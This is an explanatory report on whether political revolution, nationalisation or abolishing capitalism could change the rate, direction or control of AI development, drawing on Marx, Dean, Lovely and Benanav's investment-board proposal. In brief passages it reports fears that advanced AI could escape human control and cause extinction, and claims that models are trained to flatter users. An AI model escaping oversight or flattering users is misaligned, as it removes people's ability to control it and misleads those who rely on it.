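# Can political revolution or the abolition of capitalism redirect the development of AI?

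## What "redirecting AI" and "abolishing capitalism" mean

Private companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They raise money from investors, buy or rent very large numbers of specialised chips, and sell access to the software to businesses and the public. Some people on the political left blame this arrangement for much of what they dislike about AI: how fast it develops, what firms use it for, and how few people control it. If they are right, replacing the economic system, by revolution or otherwise, might change the course of AI. Their opponents answer that any industrial society would build much the same systems, or that taxes, regulation and public investment could steer AI with far less upheaval.

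The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang summed up the first view in 2021, when he said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders return to that remark in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). They blame market incentives for much of the trouble with AI, and report that Americans say by a wide margin that it is moving too fast. Since Chiang's remark, fear of catastrophe has been added to the older worries about jobs and concentrated wealth. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of "oligarchs".

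### Rate, direction and control

"Redirecting AI" can mean three different things, and the evidence for each differs.

Redirecting AI can mean changing the rate at which it advances. A writer for ZNetwork, a left-wing website, imagines a switch with three positions: AI development continues as before, pauses until an independent agency has an acceptable plan for it, or shuts down. The US senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres, which would also slow AI development because developers need somewhere to put the chips that train larger systems.

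Redirecting AI means changing which kinds of systems developers build and for what uses. Apertus, an AI model that Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres made together, is a working example. According to Schneier and Sanders, its makers used only data licensed for the purpose, existing public computers, and hydropower. Schneier and Sanders also describe how one tool can serve opposite uses. An AI assistant might give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers might give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors.

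A change of control alters who owns and commands AI systems. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes Senator Sanders's bill, which would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to give half their stock to a public fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares.

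These changes can happen separately. Apertus, for example, does not require any American company to slow down. A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under a 2025 agreement but received no seat on the board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes.

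Advocates of public ownership often expect it to bring the other changes with it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reports that Senator Sanders said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two best-known AI laboratories into public agencies if investors abandon them. The agencies could then limit training according to its cost and public benefit, and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in most definitions means a system able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Both are predictions about what a public owner would do, and it could choose otherwise. Senator Sanders's fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year out of AI shares, which would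 also give them a reason to want those shares to rise.

### Capitalism, and four things people call its abolition

In this report, capitalism means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people work for wages, and investment follows expected profit. Many people use the word more loosely to mean the economic status quo, and some economists reserve it for economies with markets in capital. A steep wealth tax or a state takeover of two AI laboratories would disrupt the status quo but leave the economy capitalist in the sense used here. Abolition means replacing private ownership and profit-led investment with some other way of deciding what gets built. The term is used for at least four different arrangements.

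Under **state ownership with central planning**, state bodies own industry and set output and investment by plan, as in the Soviet Union. A ministry would decide whether to build a data centre, and the state would fund it through the plan whether or not it made money.

**Market socialism** keeps firms, prices and competition but transfers the firms from private owners to the state, public funds or their own workers. An AI company under this system would still have to compete for customers. Yugoslavia came closest to this model, starting in the 1950s.

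**Democratic control of investment** transfers a narrower set of decisions. Elected or representative bodies decide which new capacity society pays for, and they weigh profit against other aims or disregard it. Shops and consumer prices may remain. The economic historian Aaron Benanav has designed one such system.

A **post-growth economy** gives up rising output as a goal and caps the use of energy and materials. The idea is more about an economy's purpose than its ownership, so its supporters can combine it with several forms of ownership. Large data centres would be an obvious candidate for a cap.

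A political revolution, the overthrow of a government by mass pressure from outside its own rules, is different from all of these. Crowds drove Ferdinand Marcos from power in the Philippines in 1986 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia in 2011, but private ownership survived in both countries. Economic systems have also changed without a revolution. In China after 1978, the ruling party itself dismantled much of central planning, and in parts of Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, Soviet-backed governments took over industry without a mass uprising. Even in Russia, where revolution and economic change are popularly linked, the first five-year plan began eleven years after the 1917 revolution. A revolution that changes only the government would therefore affect AI only through what the new government then did.

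### What frontier AI needs, and who pays for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A developer makes one by training a model, which means running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers step by step to improve the model's outputs. Training the model and then running it for users both require processing power, or compute. Compute requires advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures, and as much electricity as a city uses. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Developers also need data, much of which they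 have taken from the web without payment, and researchers, who are scarce enough to command very high salaries.

The chips and buildings dominate the bill. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital goods, by the count of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, 84% more than a year before. The *Financial Times* arrived at $207 billion, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays; the gap seems to lie in the leases that Fitzgerald includes for Amazon. For the whole of 2026 the companies' own guidance comes to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

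| Company | Capital spending expected for 2026 (guidance of October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this goes on AI, though AI accounts for most of the increase.

Until recently these firms could cover their capital spending from their own earnings, but as a group they no longer can. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that from January to September 2026 the five spent $556.9 billion on capital goods, against $542.9 billion in cash from their operations. They cut the share of that cash they return to shareholders from 27.4% to 9.3%. They also borrowed, issuing $218 billion in bonds over the same nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

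Specialist AI laboratories depend even more on outside money. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, priced its first public share sale at $83 a share, which would raise about $79 billion for the company before fees. Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company has committed $900 billion to computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Anthropic's sales were running at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), so that $70 billion alone would take up most of its current revenue.

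This spending has helped increase the compute used to train frontier language models, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of four to six times. Training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year. Dividing five by 3.5 gives roughly 1.4, close to the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI finds in what a dollar of AI chips can do. On this rough arithmetic, training compute would still grow by 40 or 50% a year if budgets were frozen, far less than fivefold. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending. AI progress also comes from researchers finding ways to get more from the same chips, which a budget freeze would not stop.

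### The state's part

For its first few decades, AI research in the United States depended largely on military funding. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology millions of dollars for computing research that included AI, and it soon became the field's main patron at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon as well. Its early grants gave researchers considerable freedom. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited defence money to research with a direct military purpose, and the agency turned towards projects with visible applications and cut some of its AI work in the 1970s. Funding returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on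 goals that included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. A later DARPA project produced the research behind Apple's assistant Siri. Changes in the terms of public funding have therefore altered both the pace and the direction of AI development without a change of economic system.

The state is currently a small investor in the AI industry, though it gives the industry important support. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* lists publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives as examples. The Trump administration has taken stakes in semiconductor, mineral and quantum-computing firms, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports, and Trump has said that he "might" do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic. These investments are small by the industry's standards. In the third quarter of 2026, four technology companies' capital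 spending equaled the price of the government's Intel stake about every four days. Schneier and Sanders put the entire research and development portfolio that Congress oversees at $200 billion, which is less than those companies' capital spending in that quarter.

### How an economic system could act on AI

Abolishing capitalism would affect AI most directly through its funding. Frontier AI depends on investors who will put up very large sums years before they know the return. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by The Business Times, that some of its suppliers rely on outside finance, and that capacity may arrive late or not at all if that finance becomes unavailable. An economy without private capital markets would end this source of funding, but AI would not necessarily be short of money, since a government can also pay for data centres.

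Economic systems also set the goals that guide investment. Schneier and Sanders argue that developers train models to flatter users and sound confident because customers like such models. Profit goals may also discourage caution. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that quarterly guidance to shareholders and computing contracts that Anthropic reportedly cannot cancel create a strong incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. The article does not document a case in which shareholders prevented a pause.

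Property law determines who may use the chips, the data and the finished models, and who is liable for damage. The same article points out that limited liability, which caps a shareholder's loss at the sum invested, is based on the assumption that firms can compensate the people they harm, and that no firm could do so after a catastrophe. Lawmakers can change these rules one at a time. Kim mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety and leave the rest to private investors.

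Competition between firms can override what their owners and managers would prefer. Schneier and Sanders say this happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, which then became the kind their founders had feared. Their rivals sell models that perform about as well, and other developers, many of them Chinese, give away models that are only months behind, so a laboratory that stops improving its models soon has little to sell.

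The four versions of abolition would touch these channels very unevenly.

| | Money for AI | Goal of investment | Ownership | Competition between firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | State budget | Targets in the plan | State | Mostly ends at home |
| Market socialism | Public banks or funds, firms' earnings | Still largely sales | State, public funds or workers | Continues |
| Democratic control of investment | Public bodies allocate it | Several aims at once | Varies by design | Weaker, may continue in sales |
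| Post-growth economy | Limited by ceilings on energy and materials | Sufficiency | Varies by design | Varies by design |

Market socialism would transform control of AI firms, but a worker-owned firm would still face rivals and need revenue, so the effect on the rate and direction of AI development could be small.

### What a "yes" requires

Anyone who says that revolution or the end of capitalism can redirect AI has to defend three claims. One is that the change can happen early enough to matter. TAG24 gives Senator Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing Congress, even though the bill would leave most of the economy in private hands.

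The change must also bind developers in every country that matters, and which countries matter depends on the goal. A single country can build a public model or take over its own laboratories, but it cannot slow AI progress worldwide if developers elsewhere, including those in China, are able and willing to continue.

Finally, the people running the new order have to want something different from AI and be able to get it. Technological determinists, who think that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies mostly adapt, doubt that this would happen. Socialists disagree about whether a technology made under capitalism can serve other ends unchanged once its owners change. Some think it can, a view often called the neutrality thesis. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes the contrary position of the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who held that capitalist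 technology embodies a drive for unlimited expansion and control, so new owners could not simply put it to other purposes. If he was right, most of the work of redirecting AI would remain after the data centres were taken over.

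## The view that capitalism drives AI development

The case that capitalism drives AI development rests on an argument Karl Marx published in 1867, that competition forces firms to adopt labour-saving machines whatever their owners think of the consequences. People who apply the argument to AI add that AI could save more labour than any earlier machine.

### Marx's extra penny

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx imagines a worker who makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence worth of materials and tools. The worker's labour adds another sixpence, so the article sells for 12 pence, or one shilling. Over the day the worker adds six shillings of value and receives five in wages. The employer keeps the remaining shilling, which Marx calls surplus value.

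One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each still uses sixpence of materials, but the day's labour now adds only threepence to each because it is spread over twice as many, so Marx values each article at ninepence. The employer has twice as many to sell and must win customers from his rivals, so he undercuts them by charging tenpence. That is still a penny above each article's value, which on 24 articles earns him two shillings a day on top of the shilling he made before.

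The first two rows below give Marx's own figures, per worker per day. The other two apply his prices and costs to the rivals.

| | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials | Wages | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 12 | 12 pence | 12 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |
| The first firm to double its output | 24 | 10 pence | 20 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 3 shillings |
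| A rival that keeps the old method and matches the price | 12 | 10 pence | 10 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | a loss of 1 shilling |
| Every firm uses the new method | 24 | 9 pence | 18 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |

A rival that keeps the old method loses a shilling a day on every worker, so it has to copy the new method or close. Once every firm has copied it, competition brings the price down to ninepence, the extra penny disappears, and each employer is back to making a shilling a day per worker. The old method has gone by then, and the next improvement restarts the sequence. Marx calls this a "coercive law of competition". Employers as a group gain permanently only when the cheaper goods are ones that workers live on, because wages can then fall. If the daily wage fell from five shillings to three, every employer would keep three shillings per worker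 instead of one.

Marx derived these prices from hours of labour, a theory of value that few economists accept today. Even if that theory is wrong, firms are still compelled to adopt the machine as long as one firm can use it to undercut the others and nobody has the power to forbid it.

Political authorities have sometimes had the power to block a technology. Marx recounts the history of the ribbon loom, a labour-saving machine that wove several ribbons at once. Leiden's town council prohibited it after weavers rioted, Hamburg's senate had it burnt in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. These bans kept the loom out for decades, which supports the idea that the way a society makes economic decisions affects how fast its technology changes. But they worked only inside the territory of the authorities that issued them,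 and Holland had permitted the loom, under certain conditions, since 1661.

### Machines as weapons against strikes

Marx thought that employers also used machines to control their workers. He called machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes, and said that enough inventions had been made since 1830 solely for this purpose to fill a history. His leading example was the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine that let mill owners dismiss most of their adult male spinners and keep adolescents and children. Marx also quotes Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, who wrote that with the help of science "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility."

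Marx's best evidence comes from James Nasmyth, an employer and the inventor of the steam hammer. Nasmyth told an official commission on trade unions that the engineers' long strikes of 1851 had led him to bring in machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut the number of men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

Nasmyth's testimony supports a weaker claim than Marx's. The strikes prompted him to act, but the machines also halved his adult workforce, and competition would probably have spread them anyway. An employer who wants only to cut costs will choose the cheapest machine, but one who also wants control over his workers could prefer one design over another that costs the same, as the historian David Noble later argued about American machine tools. If control matters much, capitalism affects the direction of technology as well as its rate.

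### Replacing labour altogether

In Marx's example, the employer spreads five shillings of wages over more goods but still pays the five shillings. AI developers hope to let employers stop paying wages. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this central to his book *Obsolete* (2026), where he says AGI is best understood as a machine that "produces labor itself". The tractor and the loom replaced some work, but owners still needed people for the rest. By contrast, AGI as OpenAI defines it is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

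Employers, who would buy such a system, are in much the same position as the firms in Marx's table. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI companies mainly sell a way to replace workers, because an employer will pay more for a tool that removes a worker's salary than for one that helps the worker. Butterick is a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over their use of copyrighted work, so he is not a neutral observer, but he cites a revealing case. In early 2026 a technology executive dismissed 40% of his employees and gave AI as the reason. The company's shares rose by nearly 25% before anyone could know whether AI would do the work.

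An employer can therefore gain from talk of replacement even if the technology disappoints. New Labor Forum places the current discussion of AI in a long history of employers telling workers that technology is making human labour less valuable. Workers who believe this are less likely to ask for a raise. Lovely's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026) traces the wish for labour discipline back to the first computers. It cites a Stanford analysis of payroll data, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. In an update of August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, though the gap for young workers had persisted. So far the evidence fits a fall in the hiring of beginners better than the end of wage labour.

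The laboratories face similar competition, since rivals soon match any better model, and they also have investors to repay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a 2026 Marxist journal article, reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. Butterick argues that modest products, such as an assistant that finds photographs of a user's dog, cannot earn back hundreds of billions of dollars, but that a share of the world's wages might. Some Marxist economists add that AI draws so much capital because profitable investments elsewhere have become scarce.

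Full automation raises a difficulty for Marx's theory. He held that only labour adds new value, which is why the same amount of labour adds six shillings whether it produces 12 articles or 24. A workshop without workers would therefore add none. Each employer would still profit from being the first to dismiss everyone, but if all of them did so, there would be no surplus value left and few people with wages to spend.

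Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) wrote the main book-length study of AI and Marxist theory, *Inhuman Power*, before ChatGPT existed. They call AI a kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. They apply ideas to it such as surplus value and surplus population, Marx's term for people whom employers no longer need. They also argue against left accelerationism, the view that socialists should take over capitalist automation and push it further until it frees everyone from work. They warn that capital might come to need far fewer people, and that workers who are no longer needed cannot threaten to stop working. The book nevertheless closes with a chapter called "Communist AI".

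### AI as capital

Jodi Dean, an American political theorist, argues in *AI is Capital* (2026) that AI is itself capital, not just something capital pays for, and that a person who talks to a chatbot is talking to capital. *Speaking to capital* lists what she means by this: the hardware, the investors' money, the human knowledge that companies have turned into data, and the labour at every stage. She regards capital as a process of accumulation that nobody directs and that goes on whatever it produces, just as an investor does not care whether a factory makes bullets or dolls. People produced the training data together over centuries, and a few companies now treat it as their own.

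Dean therefore sees a campaign against a data centre as a form of class struggle, which she likens to smashing the conveyor belts on an assembly line. She argues that if residents block data centres, compute stays scarce and its price rises, so replacing a worker with AI costs an employer more. She cites the journalist Karen Hao for the estimate that local resistance stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025, and says that some businesses already find AI more expensive than people. She concedes that this is partly because they do not yet know how to use it well. As they learn, scarce compute will protect fewer jobs, so this effect could be temporary.

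In *The inevitability fetish*, Dean also argues that claims that nobody can stop AI help to bring about what they predict. She quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." AI companies, she argues, need investors to put billions into a technology whose uses nobody has fully worked out, and investors are more willing to do so if they believe AI is coming anyway. If they stopped believing it, there would be less money for chips and electricity, and AI would become less inevitable.

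This is plausible for companies that depend on outside investment, and it gives critics a reason to challenge the claim in public. It does not show that the claim is false, since a prediction that raises money can still be right. Dean ends her essay by suggesting that talk of inevitability rests on a belief about human nature, that the strong will always pursue more strength, and concludes that AI is "fundamentally about power". This creates a difficulty for her own side, because if the pursuit of power drives AI, powerful people in a socialist state would have reason to want it too.

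### Capitalism and extinction risk

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a January cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, extended the argument to a danger that most socialists had ignored. Lovely took seriously the fear that an advanced AI system could escape human control and kill everyone, and cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He wrote that companies were racing towards such systems anyway, without a workable plan for understanding them, and were cutting corners on safety to gain market share. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman had said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies."

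Competition makes this worse because the company that wins the race collects the profits, while all of humanity bears the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that AGI could kill everyone, described AI to Lovely as a machine that prints gold until it ignites the atmosphere. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and would expect a firm to take too little care to prevent it. A firm that did take care would fall behind a rival that did not, like the employer in Marx's example who keeps the old method.

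Lovely headed the economic part of his article "Capitalism Makes It Worse", a more careful claim than saying capitalism is the cause. His later recommendations go further. In *My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he admits that he had looked for moderate proposals that would not get him "written off as naive", and says that only stopping adequately avoids the dangers. His *Guardian* article of 10 September 2026 was headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down".

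Lovely's model is the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which he credits with turning President Reagan towards arms control. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, published when the book came out, he promoted a national walkout to "Freeze AI" on 20 October and a coalition for democratic control over AI. Such a coalition would pressure existing governments and leave private ownership in place. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he likewise calls for taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Someone can therefore accept most of the argument that capitalism drives AI development and still look for a remedy within capitalism.

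### Losses, and motives other than money

The leading AI companies lose a lot of money, which is odd if profit drives AI. According to New Left Review, OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud services alone is almost twice what it earns. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026), an economist and former Greek finance minister, says this cannot last because the costs of language models rise exponentially while subscription revenue rises roughly linearly.

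Defenders of the capitalist explanation can answer that investment follows expected profit, which may be years away. Early investors do not need to wait for it, because they can sell their shares to someone more hopeful. The money a laboratory loses also often becomes another company's revenue. New Left Review points to Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would then buy Nvidia's chips, and notes that OpenAI's spending on cloud services enriches Microsoft, its main backer.

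The answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any spending can be attributed to a hope of profit. A test would come if investors lost that hope. If funding then fell and frontier development slowed sharply, the theory would have passed. If governments stepped in and kept the data centres growing, profit would prove to have been only one of several sources of support. Varoufakis expects AI companies to find another source of income. He argues that they are moving from selling subscriptions to collecting rents through digital platforms, as Amazon does from anyone who trades there. He calls this technofeudalism rather than capitalism, so on his account abolishing markets in the ordinary sense would target the wrong system.

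Another problem for this view is that some influential people had reasons other than profit to want AGI. Lovely's 2024 article reports that Larry Page, who co-founded Google, considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), said that humans should not resist being succeeded by AI. At seventeen, Yudkowsky demanded a digital superintelligence to end dictatorship, hunger and death. He later came to dread the idea, but Altman credits him with helping DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, secure early funding, and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

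Marx wrote that a manufacturer who makes shirts more cheaply need not intend to lower wages in general, although he contributes to it by doing so. Competition selects firms by their results, whatever their owners intend. On this argument, visionaries may found AI laboratories, but the laboratories that grow are the ones whose plans attract billions from investors. Yudkowsky's ideas reached DeepMind through money from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel.

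The reply explains the industry's size and haste well, but it is weaker at explaining the wish to build AGI at all, which enthusiasts held long before it looked profitable. Without private capital they would presumably have carried on with fewer chips, as AI researchers did for decades on military grants. In *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a review of research across the social sciences, Deranty and Corbin (2022) attribute much of AI's development to the pursuit of profit, but they also point to rivalry between nations and grant that digital technology has some momentum of its own.

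### Explaining the pace and changing the path

Comparing countries gives some support to the claim that capitalism explains how fast AI is advancing. The Chinese government has pledged $295 billion for AI over five years, or about $59 billion a year, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review of a book by Cory Doctorow. If American private investment is 23 times China's, then China's is roughly $12 billion a year. American private investors would then be putting in about four times as much each year as China's government and private investors combined. The comparison is rough because it sets a pledge against money already committed, and China has a large market economy of its own. But no state has yet matched private investors' willingness to invest in AI.

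Even if capitalism drives AI development, ending capitalism might not change the path of AI, because another cause could be enough to drive it. Anyone who argues that ending capitalism would change that path has to show that military rivalry, national prestige or officials' own ambitions would not produce a similar effort.

Lovely summarized the 2024 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, and readers there debated this point. One objected that the Soviet Union had built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and that the Chinese state is eager for AI progress. Another thought that capitalism makes a difference because people who own computing equipment receive the income from it. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of national output on chips, but the officials responsible would gain little from it personally.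 Someone replied that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but not by enough to make changing the economic system a useful intervention.

Lovely answered that he had described the world as it is and had made few claims about a different system. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely still expected governments to pursue it less aggressively than firms. A firm can raise its profits enormously by cutting labour costs, whereas a government also has to consider stability and popular support, and is more likely to pay to reduce a risk that threatens everyone. This argument for slower development under public control is weaker when a government fears a rival state more than unrest among its own unemployed.

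Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that if AI causes mass unemployment, the fault will lie with "the capitalist system" and not with AI. This claim concerns who benefits from AI, and it needs fewer assumptions than a claim about the rate or direction of AI's development. The same machines, built at the same speed, could leave dismissed workers destitute or give everyone a shorter week, depending on who owns them and how the income is shared. Marx similarly argued that a factory owner who raises output tenfold has no reason to shorten the working day. Abolishing capitalism could therefore change who gains from AI while leaving its technical development much as it was, although a large enough programme of taxes and transfers could, in principle, do the same.

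### Stop AI or take it over

People who agree that capitalism drives AI development disagree about what to do with the technology. Some want workers to own it. Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack that use instead of the machines. Jacobin's *What a Marxist Classic Can Teach Us About Embracing AI* (2023) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on Harry Braverman, a metalworker who wrote a well-known 1970s study of how managers use technology to weaken workers. It argues that if workers controlled how they work, the same technology could relieve them of drudgery. Morley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also sees real potential in AI and blames capitalism for making people servants of the technology.

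The other camp wants AI development to end. In an exchange under Dean's essay, one contributor writes that AI under common ownership would give people more free time instead of unemployment. Another answers that the development of AI rules this out, and that pretending otherwise helps destroy the possibility. The essay's critics of AI also object to using promises of a socialist future as an excuse for not opposing AI now, since the money and electricity going into it cannot be used for anything else.

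The two camps fear different harms. New owners could remedy lost wages and concentrated wealth, but if the harm comes from systems that nobody can control, as Lovely fears, a laboratory owned by its workers would be as dangerous as one owned by shareholders. The camps also differ on whether a machine reflects the social order that produced it. Butterick draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who studied a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the harvester eliminated some 32,000 jobs. Researchers at the University of California, a public institution, had developed the machine with public money. Its design suited the largest private growers, and it would still have been a machine for large farms under a new owner.

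In *Capitalist AI*, the writer Kieran McLean wants to do everything possible to stop AI development under capitalism, for the same reason he would not have wanted the Nazis to split the atom. But he would keep machine learning for a communist society, which could ration its energy and use the technology for purposes such as medical research. This leaves open which systems such a society should build. Demarty also raises that question in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, and Evgeny Morozov and Aaron Benanav have tried to answer it in more detail.

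McLean's plan also requires opponents to halt the industry while capitalism still exists, so they would have to defeat some of the richest companies in the world before any revolution. Dean sees this problem in the moratorium on data centres proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She complains that it leaves capitalist ownership in place, and is unsure whether it is better than nothing. A moratorium that worked would be enough for someone who mainly fears extinction, regardless of who owned the data centres.

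## Proposals for choosing technologies after capitalism

A society that had taken over its data centres would still have to decide what to run in them. The most detailed proposal comes from Aaron Benanav, who teaches at Cornell University. In two essays for *New Left Review* in 2025, he described a "multi-criterial economy" that would pursue several aims at once, such as clean air, good work and free time, without converting them into a single measure like profit or output. It would put investment under democratic control and end private ownership of firms. In response, socialist writers argued over whether any society can decide in advance what AI is for.

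### Two currencies and no retained profit

Benanav thinks markets are useful and do not by themselves make firms pursue profit. In his account, firms pursue it because it pays their owners and finances their growth. He would keep markets but stop profit from doing either. This requires two digital currencies that nobody can exchange for each other, he explains in *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (2025), the Spanish edition of the second essay.

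| | Credits | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds them | Individuals | Firms and associations |
| Where they come from | A basic income, plus pay for work | A share of the social budget, according to consumer spending or the number of people served |
| What they buy | Personal consumption | Supplies, labour, and the use of land and equipment |
| What happens to them | They vanish when someone spends them at a firm | They vanish when a firm pays for labour or rent, or when the production cycle ends |

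A bakery's customers would pay in credits, which then disappear. The bakery would receive points in proportion to its share of consumer spending and use them to pay for flour, ovens and staff. It could not pass leftover points to an owner or save them to open a second shop. Technical Associations, bodies modelled on guilds and trade unions, would pay the workers and hire out their labour to firms.

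Under these rules, an AI company would lose the two main rewards of success. A popular chatbot would earn it a larger operating budget, but its founders could not get rich from shares, and the company could not use its revenue to build a bigger data centre.

The Soviet Union once had a similar barrier. State enterprises used non-cash roubles, held only as bank entries, while households used cash. Benanav says the barrier broke down when the reforms of the late 1980s loosened financial controls, and that unpaid debts then soared and supplies failed. He expects software to enforce the separation better than officials did. Software can block the conversion of points into credits, but it would have more trouble stopping a manager from giving a supplier a good contract in exchange for a holiday.

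### Who would decide on investment

Voters would first decide what share of the economy's resources to put into each broad purpose. In Benanav's example, they give 25% to public services, 25% to goods for individual consumption, 20% to associations, 15% to administration and 15% to future development. In the conference talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) suggests setting aside 20% for investment and dividing it among about twenty Investment Boards, one for each sector from agriculture to defence.

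Workers, users of the sector's output and local communities would elect representatives to each board, who might sit alongside technical experts. Firms would submit proposals that state their costs in points and their benefits in kind, such as cleaner air or less tiring shifts. Reviewers would reject any proposal that costs more and delivers less than a rival on every count. No formula can rank the rest, so the board would vote and fund the most popular proposals until its budget ran out. Members could back the same project for different reasons. They could also force a run-off between incompatible projects, or veto one that undermines values people care about. The talk does not specify how many members a veto would need. If one member could use it, a board might approve very little, and if it required a majority, it would add nothing to the ordinary vote.

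Benanav would give the boards a public statistical system, the Data Matrix. It would record purchases by firms and, anonymously, by consumers, and link them to energy use, waste, working conditions and well-being. Anyone could use it, perhaps through an interface like ChatGPT, to forecast what might happen if investment moved from one use to another. Citizens could petition to change what it measures. Neither firms nor boards would have to follow its forecasts.

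### A school system and a frontier model

In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav describes how an AI project would pass through this system. Teachers could begin without anyone's permission, using their school's ordinary budget to try existing AI tools and give staff time to learn what they are good for. If that went well, the district might want its own application, fitted to its curriculum, with the hardware and technical staff to run it in every school. Benanav imagines this costing 20 to 30 million points in a year when the education sector has 100 million to invest. A project that large would have to go to the board.

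The AI system might compete there with proposals for new classrooms or a training college. Reviewers would ask whether another proposal could help pupils as much for fewer points. The Data Matrix might forecast the system's electricity use and its effect on teachers' hours, and a teachers' association could dispute how it measures learning. If the board voted in favour, 70 to 80 million points would remain for everything else, and everyone could see what the AI system had displaced. In a capitalist economy, a company with willing investors could build the same product without anyone weighing it against classrooms.

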